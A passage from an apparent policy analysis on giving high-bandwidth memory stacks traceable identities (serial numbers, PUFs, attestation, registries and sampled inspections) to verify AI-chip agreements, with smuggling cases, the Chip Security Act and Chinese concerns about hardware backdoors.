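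A passive interposer might support a simpler version. Tashdid and colleagues mention earlier PUFs that race signals from one die to another through the package's wiring. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Samsung's HBM4 already measures and compensates for small timing differences between its channels after each power-up. A similar circuit could time signals on the wires to the host. Its readings would depend on the base die, the interposer and the host together, so moving the stack should change them. Somebody would have to test whether the wires differ enough between packages and whether heat hides the differences.

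Step 3 of InterPUF is the most useful for existing packages, since it doesn't need a special interposer. The host could store the value for each stack, using its own secret in place of R. This would tie the stacks to the processor, which for most purposes is as good as tying them to the package. But the check would then depend on the host's designer, who might work for the party under inspection.

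### Why record both

An identity in the base die stays with the stack if someone moves it to another package, so it does not show which package the stack is in. An identity in the interposer identifies the assembled package, but it remains behind when a stack is removed and therefore cannot be used to track that stack.

Suppose a packaging plant builds package P1 with stacks S1 to S8. Two years later, the owner takes out S4 for use at a secret site and replaces it with S900, a genuine stack that the registry lists as an unused spare. An inspector then examines P1:

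| What the registry recorded | What the inspector finds | Does the swap show? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine stacks, without their packages | Eight genuine stacks | No |
| Packages, without their stacks | P1, where it should be | No |
| Both, linked at assembly | P1 with S900 in place of S4 | Yes |

With the linked record, an inspector can detect the loss of S4 from one reading of one package and will know which stack to look for. With only a registry of stacks, the verifier would have to check every stack the owner had declared to detect the loss. Even then, S4 might respond from the secret site if the owner relayed the challenge.

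Packaging plants could make this record cheaply during final test. The record could also help detect the reported smuggling of stacks on useless processors, because anyone who later read one of those stacks in a different package would see the mismatch. If the interposer is passive, the host's serial number can be used instead of P1.

Linked numbers are no safer than single ones if the owner reports them, so either the inspector has to read the numbers or the host and stacks have to be authenticated with secret keys. Owners would also have to report legitimate repairs, because an unreported repair would look like a swap.

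### Identification without a circuit

Inspectors can learn a good deal from a package that has no identity circuit. The printing on the outside is the easiest evidence to collect, but also the weakest. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* gives a component number and the package's dimensions, 76.8 by 72.0 by 4.9 millimetres, which identify the product but are the same for every unit. A serial number on the lid could distinguish units, but someone could replace the lid or reprint the number.

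X-rays can show what is under a package's lid without damaging the package. Semiconductor Engineering reports that packaging and test firms already use X-ray and infrared imaging. An inspector could count the stacks, compare their positions with a reference image and look for chips that shouldn't be there. Two stacks of the same model would look alike, so imaging can't reveal that one has been carefully swapped for another.

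A teardown reveals far more. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* describes a Micron HBM3E stack that analysts removed from an Nvidia accelerator, X-rayed, cut through and stripped layer by layer. They found twelve 24-gigabit core dies on a base die and identified which generation of Micron's process made the core dies. They also described the spacing of the connections, the density of the vias, the bonding materials, the chemistry of the filler between dies and how the dies had been cut apart. Matching all of these details would be much harder than copying a maker code.

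Teardowns have already identified who made the parts in an AI accelerator, which a treaty verifier would want to know. TechInsights took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and found parts from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* reports that the memory was HBM2E from both Korean firms, which suggests that Huawei was using stockpiles. The analysts had to have the chips in hand, but they did not need help from Huawei or the memory makers.

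The teardowns could establish who made the stacks, but the published accounts don't show when each stack was made or how it reached Huawei. The stacks' serial-number records should include the week of manufacture, which would be better evidence of stockpiling than the age of the product generation. A teardown also can't distinguish a declared stack from an undeclared one made on the same production line.

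Inspectors can cut open only a limited number of stacks, because doing so destroys the stack and usually ruins the accelerator. If 1% of accelerators contain memory from an undeclared factory, inspectors have to take apart about 300 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. X-rays and serial numbers can help them choose more suspicious ones. They should also take every electronic reading before the first cut, because a PUF cannot be read once the die can no longer be powered.

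## What it would take to make stacks traceable, tested on hard cases

Recent experience with AI processors suggests that an identity nobody can copy isn't enough to make HBM stacks traceable, although the case for new circuits in the base die assumes that it is. Nvidia's chips have serial numbers, and there is no public sign that anyone forged them at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia servers. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that when Nvidia audited the company in late 2025, it found only about 86,000 of the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Whether or not any chips were smuggled, the auditors' problem was finding them, and a better identity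 inside each chip wouldn't have helped with that.

### What a registry needs besides identities

Traceability depends on at least five conditions outside the silicon:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Enrolment of every stack at the factory | The maker leaves some stacks out, and the verifier has no record to compare them with |
| A registry that sender and receiver both update at each transfer | A stack disappears between two firms, and each blames the other |
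| Readers at packaging plants and data centres | Firms fill the registry with numbers from shipping lists, whatever is in the box |
| Access for inspectors, including to warehouses and unopened boxes | The owner decides which stacks the inspectors see |
| A rule for losses and scrap | Working stacks leave the count as broken ones |

The database is the easy part of making stacks traceable, because an ordinary commercial one can handle the load. If each of the 47 million stacks estimated earlier for Nvidia's 2026 output changed hands five times in a year, the registry would receive 235 million entries, or about seven per second.

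Making both sides report each transfer is worth the extra paperwork because comparing their reports can reveal discrepancies, as it already does with customs data. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such a gap can have innocent causes, such as goods filed under different codes, and the title describes the data only as consistent with smuggling. A registry could make the same comparison for single stacks. If a packaging plant hadn't confirmed a delivery within a month, say, the verifier would know which stacks to ask about and which two firms to ask.

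Access is likely to cause more arguments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told US senators in December 2026 that the company had stopped selling to Megaspeed after the customer appeared unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed equipment (Prokerala, *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, 2026). Boxed accelerators are common in a fast-growing data centre, so an owner can always plausibly explain having some. The stacks inside have no power, so they can't answer a challenge. Inspectors therefore need the right to open boxes and run the accelerators inside, or at least to put numbered seals on boxes they have already checked.

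A weak rule for scrapped stacks could undermine the other tracking rules. Suppose a country has 20 million installed stacks, of which 2% fail each year. If it reports 3%, it can remove 200,000 working stacks from the count annually, enough for 25,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. No outsider knows the true failure rate well enough to dispute the extra percentage point. A safer rule would keep every stack in the count until an inspector has seen its remains. The test port may still return a serial number after the memory has failed, since it uses separate circuits. When it doesn't, a laboratory could examine a few of the failed stacks to confirm that they are the declared product and not dummies.

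Packaging plants need the same rule, because some stacks break while being joined to the host. A plant that reports more broken stacks than it has can divert new ones before they enter an accelerator.

### The stack count

With these conditions in place, the verifier can keep accounts:

Stacks made = installed + in stock + scrapped + missing

Makers report the first number. Readings at data centres give the second, and checks of warehouses and scrap give the third and fourth. Subtracting the last three from the first gives the number of missing stacks.

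Suppose a maker has enrolled 10 million stacks, and the verifier can account for 9.1 million in accelerators, 600,000 in stock and 250,000 scrapped. That leaves 50,000 missing, enough for 6,250 accelerators. If the verifier had only totals, the gap could easily be a counting error, since a 1% error in the number installed would be 91,000 stacks. With individual identities, the verifier has a list of the missing stacks and can ask the last recorded holder of each one where it is.

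Stack IDs also keep an owner from hiding missing stacks by substituting others. If an owner replaced 50,000 new stacks with 50,000 old or unregistered ones, the totals would still balance, but the individual IDs wouldn't match the records.

Undeclared stacks are a different problem because the equation doesn't include them. If the factory that finishes 70 stacks declares 50 and sends the other 20 to a secret site, its accounts still balance at 50. No circuit in a stack, however good, will alert the verifier that the stack was never declared. The verifier has to find the stack itself or notice that declared production is too low for the wafers and materials the factory used. One way to notice is to compare declared production with the cap from base-die output. If the verifier can estimate production to within 5%, a maker of 10 million stacks could still hide 500,000, ten times as many as are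 missing in the example.

Even a gap in the registered stacks doesn't prove cheating. Megaspeed's 50,000 chips might have been in China, in a warehouse nobody had visited yet, or in boxes. Grunewald reports that two of the eight data centre operators Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers, while Huang says Nvidia counted every chip. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that in November 2026, about a year after the audit, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors. An agreement would need a deadline after which unexplained stacks count as a violation, or disputes like this could last as long as the stacks are useful.

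### Five cases

The five cases below assume that each feature works as designed and that attestation can also identify the host paired with the stack.

| Case | Serial number | PUF | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory shipped in packages meant for easy removal | Identifies a stack if somebody finds it | Same, and exposes a copied number | Same, and the stack may stop answering after removal |
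| About 13 million stacks already in China | Useful if makers kept sales records and owners give access | Only a DRAM PUF, enrolled late | None |
| Accelerator kept offline | Needs an inspector on site | Needs an inspector on site | Needs an inspector on site; silence proves little |
| Domestic maker leaves the feature out | Absent or false | None in the base die | None |
| Some stacks swapped in a declared data centre | Works if inspectors take the reading | Works if inspectors take the reading | Works, and can cover every package remotely, but the owner may relay answers |

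### Removed memory and old stockpiles

In late 2024 and early 2025, companies reportedly shipped Samsung HBM to China in packages with very simple processors, and buyers could later remove the memory. US rules judged such packages mainly by their processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis exposed the scheme. In its later analysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) thought that the scheme had stopped but that HBM might be reaching China in other ways.

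The smuggling may not have stopped for long. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that similar shipments were going on in November 2026, with memory from both Samsung and SK Hynix. Both companies say they comply with export rules. The report relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes or seizures, so it is weak evidence about scale. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled memory could support about 80,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerators in 2026, but that estimate is also partly a guess.

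According to the report, a broker in Shenzhen said that the price of a single HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Eight units would then cost $32,000, more than the roughly $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a complete 950DT. If that is right, smugglers can afford to lose many stacks on the way and to spend a lot on defeating a check.

Better identities would have done little to stop these shipments. The stacks were genuine, so they would have passed any test of who made them. If the packaging firm bought them openly, its registry entries would also have been correct. After removal, the stacks went to people who did not intend to let a verifier read them. The registry would have revealed a problem only when an inspector asked to see the packages and the owner couldn't produce them.

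The product itself would have been a much earlier warning. A registry that records stack and package together would show expensive memory attached to a processor that no data centre would want. An official could question that before the package left the plant, using only the existing serial numbers or the order form. Attestation would add more if the base die also worked only with its original host, which would make a removed stack nearly worthless. That lock would be a separate feature, since a stack can have an excellent identity without it.

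China's HBM stockpile is much larger than any reported smuggling. Patel and colleagues count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly to China, including 7 million between the announcement of US controls on 2 December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance on 31 December. Other suppliers and routes bring their total to 13 million. AI Frontiers attributes all 13 million to Samsung, while Epoch AI gives only a total of more than 10 million. The difference between 10 and 13 million stacks would supply 375,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, even though this is probably the best-studied transfer of HBM so far.

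Most of these sales were legal at the time. The stacks left the factory long before the necessary circuits could have been built into them, so attestation can't be added now. A DRAM PUF could be, but enrolling a stack in 2027 would show only where it was that year.

Serial numbers work better here than either of the more advanced features. If Samsung kept records of which numbers it sold to whom, it could give the verifier a list of about 11.4 million. The verifier could not use the published estimates to challenge a Chinese declaration of 11 million stacks, because that figure falls within their range. With the list, it could ask for the missing numbers one by one. This works only if Samsung's records are good and China allows readings, and neither is certain.

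Epoch AI models the stockpile as used up by the end of 2026, with the remainder and the memory smuggled in 2025 going into roughly 430,000 Ascend 910C accelerators, or 3.4 million stacks. If an agreement were signed after that, most of the memory would be spread across data centres rather than stored in warehouses. Inspectors could at least read the stacks through the Huawei processors that host them, provided those processors allow access to the test port.

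### Stacks that stay silent

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some companies with valuable secrets may have legitimate reasons to keep accelerators offline. To a remote verifier, an offline accelerator looks the same as one that is broken, boxed or stolen. None of the three features changes this, because each works only when a verifier can query it.

Attestation makes the inspector's visit more useful. The inspector can bring a small device with fresh random numbers, connect it to the accelerator, collect the signed responses and check them against the registry later, so the site never has to go online. A serial number read through the owner's software would be much weaker evidence.

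An agreement could also require every stack to respond at least once every 90 days or be counted as missing. An owner could meet this deadline by bringing hidden accelerators out of storage for each response and using them in between. A response proves that the stack existed and worked that day, but doesn't show how it was used on the other 89. This is a serious weakness if the agreement limits what accelerators may do, and a smaller one if it only limits how many there are.

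A maker that leaves the feature out is harder to deal with than an offline owner. China's CXMT is the obvious example. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, expect its share of global HBM wafers to rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. Its share of finished stacks should be smaller because its yields are lower. Wang, Xie and Patel also expect Huawei and CXMT to use custom HBM that doesn't follow the JEDEC standard, in which case even the ordinary serial number isn't guaranteed.

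If the agreement allows only enrolled stacks at a declared data centre, any stack there that can't identify itself is either faulty or forbidden. China would presumably want its own memory to count as legitimate, though, so the verifier would have to enrol stacks at CXMT as it does at Samsung. The verifier can't detect stacks at a secret site, whether or not they have the feature.

Outside estimates differ too much to fill this gap. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, while AI Frontiers expected Chinese makers to produce about 7 million. (AI Frontiers calls them dies, but its arithmetic works only for whole stacks.) The estimates were made at different times and cover slightly different sets of companies, but the difference of 5 million stacks would still supply more than 600,000 accelerators.

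Low yields also make false declarations easier. Wang and colleagues put CXMT's yield for eight-layer HBM3 at 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking, or about 25% overall. A maker with yields this low expects them to improve. If its overall yield doubled to 50% while it went on declaring 25%, it could hide one stack for every stack it declared, without buying extra wafers. SK Hynix, at about 70%, couldn't hide that large a share even if its yield rose to 100%. To catch this, the verifier would have to watch finished stacks leave the test equipment at a new maker's factory, and new makers may well be the least willing to allow it.

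### Swapped stacks and the size of a sample

Identity features are most likely to work in a declared data centre, because the verifier knows where the accelerators should be and has some right to inspect them. Suppose the owner of a centre with 100,000 accelerators, each a package with eight stacks, replaces stacks in 1,000 of the packages and sends the originals to a secret site. Moving whole accelerators would probably be easier than removing stacks from finished packages, and an inspector could then also notice the change from the host's identity.

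Inspectors don't need to check all 100,000. If a share p of packages is affected, and inspectors choose n packages at random, the probability of finding at least one affected package is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Each check of a random package has a 99% chance of missing the swap, so 300 checks all miss it with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The size of the data centre hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. What matters is the share of packages affected:

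| Packages affected | Share of 100,000 | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Detecting a small theft takes a larger sample, but the owner also gains less from it. Inspectors who sample 100 packages have only a 63% chance of finding a 1% swap, but repeating this four times in a year raises the chance to 98% if the swapped stacks stay where they are. The inspectors have to pick the packages themselves and read them soon afterwards, because an owner who gets the list a week early can put the right stacks back.

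All of this assumes that a swapped package gives itself away when an inspector checks it. If it does so only with probability q, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If q, the chance that checking a swapped package reveals the swap, is 50%, then 300 checks have a 78% chance of detecting that 1% of packages were swapped. If q is 10%, that chance falls to 26%. If the owner's software supplies every serial number from a file, q is zero, and even checking all 100,000 packages would reveal no swaps. A few trustworthy readings are therefore more useful than a complete report from the owner.

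False alarms are the other limit. The sample of 300 packages contains 2,400 stacks, so if one in a thousand readings of genuine stacks fails, inspectors should expect two or three suspicious stacks per visit to an innocent data centre. Repairs that owners forgot to report will cause more mismatches. A mismatch should lead to a second reading, and then to a closer look at that package, before anyone accuses a government of a violation.

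For this case, attestation has an advantage over serial numbers and over a PUF that only an inspector can read. The verifier can challenge every stack in the data centre overnight and save its inspectors for the ones that don't respond. It still needs some visits, because the owner could relay the challenges to the missing stacks. During a visit, the inspector can disconnect a package from the network before challenging it, so the owner has no easy way to relay the challenge.

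### Records and inspections without new circuits

A sceptic could fairly conclude from these cases that new circuits aren't worth the trouble. The circuits clearly help with swapped stacks, help somewhat with offline accelerators, and do little or nothing in the other cases. Meanwhile, people have learned a good deal about AI hardware from ordinary records.

Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that a server system with 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips was in a Shanghai data centre. It had identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The system's maker, Gigabyte, then matched the numbers to a server it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai*. Gigabyte said it didn't know how the server had reached China. A registry that recorded each transfer might have narrowed down the route, but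 the existing serial numbers, which needed no special reader, were enough to link the Shanghai server to the Malaysian shipment.

Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, used Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company records to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Comparing a shipment with the data centre capacity available to house it can also raise questions, without anyone opening a server. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received servers worth at least $2.5 billion. They would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

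Permits and physical searches have also worked. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of US AI chips in 2025, and in October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted servers falsely declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). Patel and colleagues also favour inspecting processors, which they note is much easier in Malaysia than in China. They consider location tracking "technically intractable and easy to bypass".

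The sceptic is mostly right about the present. If a verifier had to choose between a perfect PUF in every new stack and a hundred more inspectors with good records, it should probably choose the inspectors. They could start with existing stacks, and the PUF would be useless without them.

But the record-based successes are less reassuring than they look, because investigators usually found the hardware after it had arrived, sometimes more than a year after the sale. The intercepted shipment was worth $12.2 million, about 0.4% of the roughly $3 billion of chips that Juniewicz thinks may have gone through Malaysia in the previous two years. Several discoveries also depended on information that nobody had tried very hard to hide. Chinese customs published the import figures, and companies listed serial numbers in documents that reporters could obtain. A government secretly breaking a treaty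 would know that verifiers read such records, and it could stop publishing or alter them.

A signed response from a stack is much harder to falsify than a customs form, and checking stacks remotely scales better than visiting them. Inspecting 300 packages in each of a thousand data centres every quarter would mean 1.2 million checks a year. At ten minutes each, these would take around 100 full-time inspectors, not counting travel. With remote checks, the same inspectors could concentrate on warehouses, factories and undeclared sites, where the circuits can't help them.

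## Who would have to build these features and who would trust them

No single company can give every HBM stack an identity, but several could start without waiting for the others. Packaging plants could start first because recording which stacks go into which package requires no new silicon. The quickest way to add a new circuit is probably through a custom base die from a company that also designs the host. China's 2025 dispute with Nvidia suggests that getting rival governments to accept that circuit may be harder than building it.

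### What each party could change

| Party | What it could do by itself | What it would need from others |
|---|---|---|
| JEDEC | Define one format for challenges and responses | Makers willing to build it |
| Memory maker | Add a PUF or secret key to its own base dies | Hosts that let a verifier reach it |
| Designer of a custom base die | Add the feature to the base die and the host together | Memory makers to build and enrol the stacks |
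| Foundry | Count the base dies it makes | Its customer's consent to number them or report the count |
| Packaging plant | Read the stacks' serial numbers and link them to packages | Hosts that allow the reading, and consent to share the records |

A common standard would cover the most stacks, but many companies would have to agree on it. JEDEC's *Global Standards for the Microelectronics Industry* describes the procedure. Members vote on a proposal, with one vote per company, revise it in response to comments, and send it to the board of directors for approval. An Nvidia employee chaired the HBM subcommittee when JEDEC published HBM4, but Nvidia has no more votes than Micron or any other member. A company that opposed identity circuits would have several chances to delay them.

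Details can also change late. In July 2024, JEDEC reported initial agreement on HBM4 speeds of up to 6.4 gigabits per second for each connection. The standard published nine months later allowed up to 8.

JEDEC's recent SPHBM4 standard keeps the core dies of HBM4 but puts them on a new base die. This base die has fewer, faster connections, so the stack can sit on a cheaper organic material instead of silicon. An optional identity standard could also leave the core dies unchanged, but it would bind only the companies that wanted to claim conformance.

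A memory maker doesn't have to wait for any of this, because it could use one of the test-port instructions that JEDEC leaves for makers' own use to start an identity check. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron might then choose three different formats, which would be a nuisance for the registry but hardly a serious obstacle.

Packaging plants already make declarations about memory to the US government. In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS, the US export control agency, tells packaging firms to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless somebody shows otherwise. An approved firm can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027, but only if the package contains no HBM. Below 30 billion, HBM makes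 no difference, so this test wouldn't have caught expensive memory attached to a very simple processor. Adding the stacks' serial numbers to the declaration would be a modest change.

### Why a proprietary base die is quicker

Nvidia designs both ends of the link in its own NVHBM accelerators. It could add an identity circuit to the base die, add the matching software to the host, and ship the two together. It wouldn't need a vote or have to keep the circuit compatible with other companies' processors. The memory makers would have to build the specified design or turn down the order.

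The drawback is incomplete coverage, although an identity feature in NVHBM could reach accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. Amazon's Trainium4 is to use NVHBM. Counterpoint Research reports that the chip designer MediaTek adopted the wider platform that includes NVHBM five days after Nvidia announced NVHBM, and said it would offer the platform to its own customers. The feature wouldn't reach accelerators that Broadcom designs for other companies, because Broadcom is, according to Counterpoint, the only large design house still outside Nvidia's platform. It also wouldn't reach Huawei, and that gap matters more for a treaty.

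If most of the world's traceable stacks used a proprietary Nvidia design, the verifier would also depend on Nvidia for documentation, repairs and changes, and other governments would have to trust an American company to describe its own circuit honestly. A sensible compromise would be to let Nvidia build the first version but require it to publish the format, so that JEDEC could adopt it later.

### Costs, and who pays when a lock misfires

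The circuit itself would add little to manufacturing cost. On a process with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, a PUF unit of 0.05 square millimetres would have a defect on about one base die in 20,000, or 50 per million. If enrolment added five seconds of testing per stack, a million stacks would take 58 extra days on a single test position, but a factory runs many in parallel.

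Design time is probably the larger expense. Engineers can buy a PUF as a finished block, but they would have to test it at HBM temperatures, connect it to the test port and let outside experts review it before production. If this work delayed a new base die by a month, the maker would lose a month's sales of complete stacks. It might also lose market share, because shares in HBM can shift a good deal within a year.

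A failure in the field is more disruptive if the circuit can lock the memory as well as report, because a broken lock stops the accelerator. When a circuit that can only report breaks, the accelerator keeps running, but an inspector has to visit. If a company had 100,000 accelerators containing 800,000 stacks, and one stack in 10,000 wrongly locked itself each year, about 80 accelerators would stop working each year. A flaw common to a whole design would be much worse. If the PUF's cells aged faster than the error correction allowed for, stacks of the same age could lock within weeks of one another.

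Somebody would then owe the data centre a lot of money. The memory maker would argue that governments had demanded the lock, the accelerator's designer would blame the memory maker, and the governments would probably blame both. An agreement that includes a lock would have to settle in advance who pays, perhaps by having the parties contribute to a fund. It seems better to start with a circuit that can only report. This gives up a real benefit, because a working lock would make stolen stacks nearly worthless, but a few large outages caused by locks could end support for the whole scheme.

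Makers have their own commercial reasons to want stacks to be identifiable. When a customer returns a failed stack, the maker wants to know whether it sold that stack, whether the warranty is still valid and which wafers the dies came from. These answers are valuable because HBM failures often bring down GPUs. But plain serial numbers already supply them as long as the customer has no reason to lie, so makers may have little commercial reason to build the stronger identity features a verifier needs.

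Authentication is useful mainly against fraud, such as selling rejected stacks as good or used stacks as new. Such fraud is presumably rare while a few large customers buy directly from three makers, but it may become more common if stacks do sell for $4,000 on the grey market. Makers probably have enough commercial reason to accept a requirement for authentication, but not enough to add it voluntarily.

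Nvidia's location software is an encouraging example of a commercial product that also serves a government's goal. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, Nvidia built the software so customers could monitor their fleets' performance, but it could also use communication delays to indicate which country a chip is in. A stack's identity might likewise be included in a service that monitors memory health, since Samsung already wants to put temperature and ageing sensors in its base dies.

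### The Chip Security Act

The nearest precedent in American law is the Chip Security Act, a bill to detect the smuggling of AI chips. In early December 2026, it was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42 to 0 in March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes this endorsement as the last approval the measures needed and says that congressional leaders had already agreed to include them. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

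The final text could still differ from the version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June. That version would make exported AI chips carry or undergo a "chip security mechanism", which can be any of these:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site.
- Periodic attestations by a reliable company that it can account for all its chips.
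- Location checks, in which a chip answers signals from a trusted server.
- Any other method that the Commerce Department finds convincing.

An attestation here is a statement by a company, whereas attestation by a base die would involve a secret key in the chip.

The text doesn't mention memory, but it may cover loose HBM stacks because it applies to products in export category 3A090, where BIS (2024) also put HBM. For the text to cover a stack, Commerce would have to decide that the stack counts as a product designed or marketed for data centres, which seems reasonable for most HBM. A loose stack can't respond to signals from a server, so its owner would have to rely on audits or company attestations.

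Even on this reading, the bill wouldn't put an identity circuit in the base die. Huizenga's text says it does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It also exempts companies that fabricate chips without designing them, which would presumably include TSMC when it makes base dies for SK Hynix. The bill leaves out products inside the United States, whereas a treaty would have to cover every party's hardware.

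The text's most useful provision for tracing memory would let Commerce keep a list of covered products, with the location and current user of each. Commerce could demand the information it needs for the list from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes the products. For HBM, the list could use existing serial numbers.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so owners could move hardware before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. The same weakness would defeat a check for swapped stacks.

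The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, told him privately that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays his interview, adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to a request for confirmation. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes of location checks already run on Nvidia's H100.

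The industry would have a better argument against a requirement for identity circuits in memory than against one for location checks. Location checks are software that can run on chips already in use. An identity circuit in an HBM base die would be new hardware, with no published prototype, in a part that accelerators can't work without. A government that wanted one should probably pay for a test chip before requiring it.

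### Does any existing rule count memory?

The February 2025 version of *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), lets companies from the United States and certain friendly countries send some HBM to China and other restricted destinations without a licence. The stacks must go straight to the packaging site, and distributors can't take part. If the packaging firm isn't from a trusted country, it has to return the finished packages to the exporter, who checks that they contain as many stacks as it sent. A gap of more than 1% is a "red flag" that stops further shipments until the exporter resolves it. An exporter that can't resolve the gap must report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

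This is a small version of the stack count a treaty would need, and it shows the limits of counting stacks without identifying them. A plant that received a million stacks could lose 10,000, enough for 1,250 accelerators, without crossing the 1% threshold. It could also keep the new stacks and return the same number of old ones. Comparing serial numbers would expose that substitution, and the exporter already has the packages it would need to check.

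The exception covers only older memory, because a stack qualifies only if its bandwidth is below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM4 stack with a bandwidth of 2,000 gigabytes per second and an area of 140.8 square millimetres has about 14. Still, the rule is a precedent for making a company reconcile the stacks sent with the stacks returned, and regulators could extend it to serial numbers without requiring a chip redesign.

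Research on hardware-enabled governance, meaning functions in a chip that help enforce rules about its use, has concentrated on processors. This makes sense because a processor has a network connection and can run security software. None of the treaty proposals mentioned earlier appears to give memory stacks an identity either. Anyone who wants memory stacks to have one will therefore have to start with the engineering as well as the politics.

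### China's questions to Nvidia

In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, an AI chip that the US had recently cleared for export to China. 3DTested reports that Nvidia replied in English and Chinese that its chips contained no kill switches, backdoors or spyware. The company said "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and urged American politicians to drop proposals for tracking or disabling features in hardware.

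The denial came at a bad moment, around the time Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking (Taipei Times, 2025). A few months earlier, Foster had told Reuters about plans for a bill that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Later in August, Tom's Hardware covered a report that US authorities had hidden trackers in some AI server shipments.

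Nvidia's denial that the H20 had a backdoor might not reassure a Chinese official, even if it was true. Nvidia could speak only for chips it had already made, and American politicians were openly discussing what future chips should do. None of this is evidence that the chip had a backdoor.

A base die invites the same suspicion, and there is some technical basis for it. The die carries all the memory's traffic, so a hidden circuit there could corrupt data or stop the memory. The circuit wouldn't need its own network connection, because an attacker could design it to react to a rare pattern of bits and then get that pattern into memory inside an ordinary file. Stealing data would be harder, because the circuit would need help from the host to get the data out.

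This danger exists in any foreign base die, but an identity feature makes suspicion harder to dispel. It gives the maker a legitimate reason to include a secret key and a region of the die that outsiders can't read.

Another worry is commercial secrecy, because a registry would show how many accelerators a company owns, where they are and how often they break. Rivals and intelligence agencies would value all three. A signed response should therefore contain only the stack's identity, its host's identity and the verifier's random number, and nothing about the workload. The location records would remain sensitive even with such limited responses.

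The verifier has the opposite fear, that the maker lied at enrolment, for example by storing a key it chose in place of a real PUF. Governments would fear this most from rival countries' chipmakers, so the US would worry about CXMT and China about Micron.

### Remedies that could satisfy both sides

Publishing the design of the identity circuit would help most if the circuit had no connection to the memory's command and data paths. Outside engineers could trace its few wires and confirm that it can report through the test port but can't interfere with the memory. The maker could keep the rest of the base die secret, but a hidden switch could be in that part.

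Joint inspection can narrow that gap. Engineers from both sides could examine the full design at the maker's site and leave without copies. But Samsung would hesitate to show its newest base die to engineers whose government supports CXMT. Inspectors would be less of a commercial threat on the test floor, where they could choose stacks at random and watch them being enrolled.

Only a teardown can show whether the finished chip matches the design. The buyer's government should choose the samples from stacks already delivered, so that the maker can't prepare special ones. Analysts would then strip the base die layer by layer and compare it with the declared layout. In the same examination, they could look for an undeclared switch and check that the PUF is real, which would address both governments' fears.

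Teardown is less likely to catch a change made to only some of the dies, because a small sample could easily miss them. Imaging all of a 3nm die would also be slow, so inspectors would probably concentrate on the identity circuit and its surroundings. Some sabotage, such as changing the chemical doping of a few transistors, leaves no trace in the layout, so a determined sceptic could always find a reason not to trust the die.

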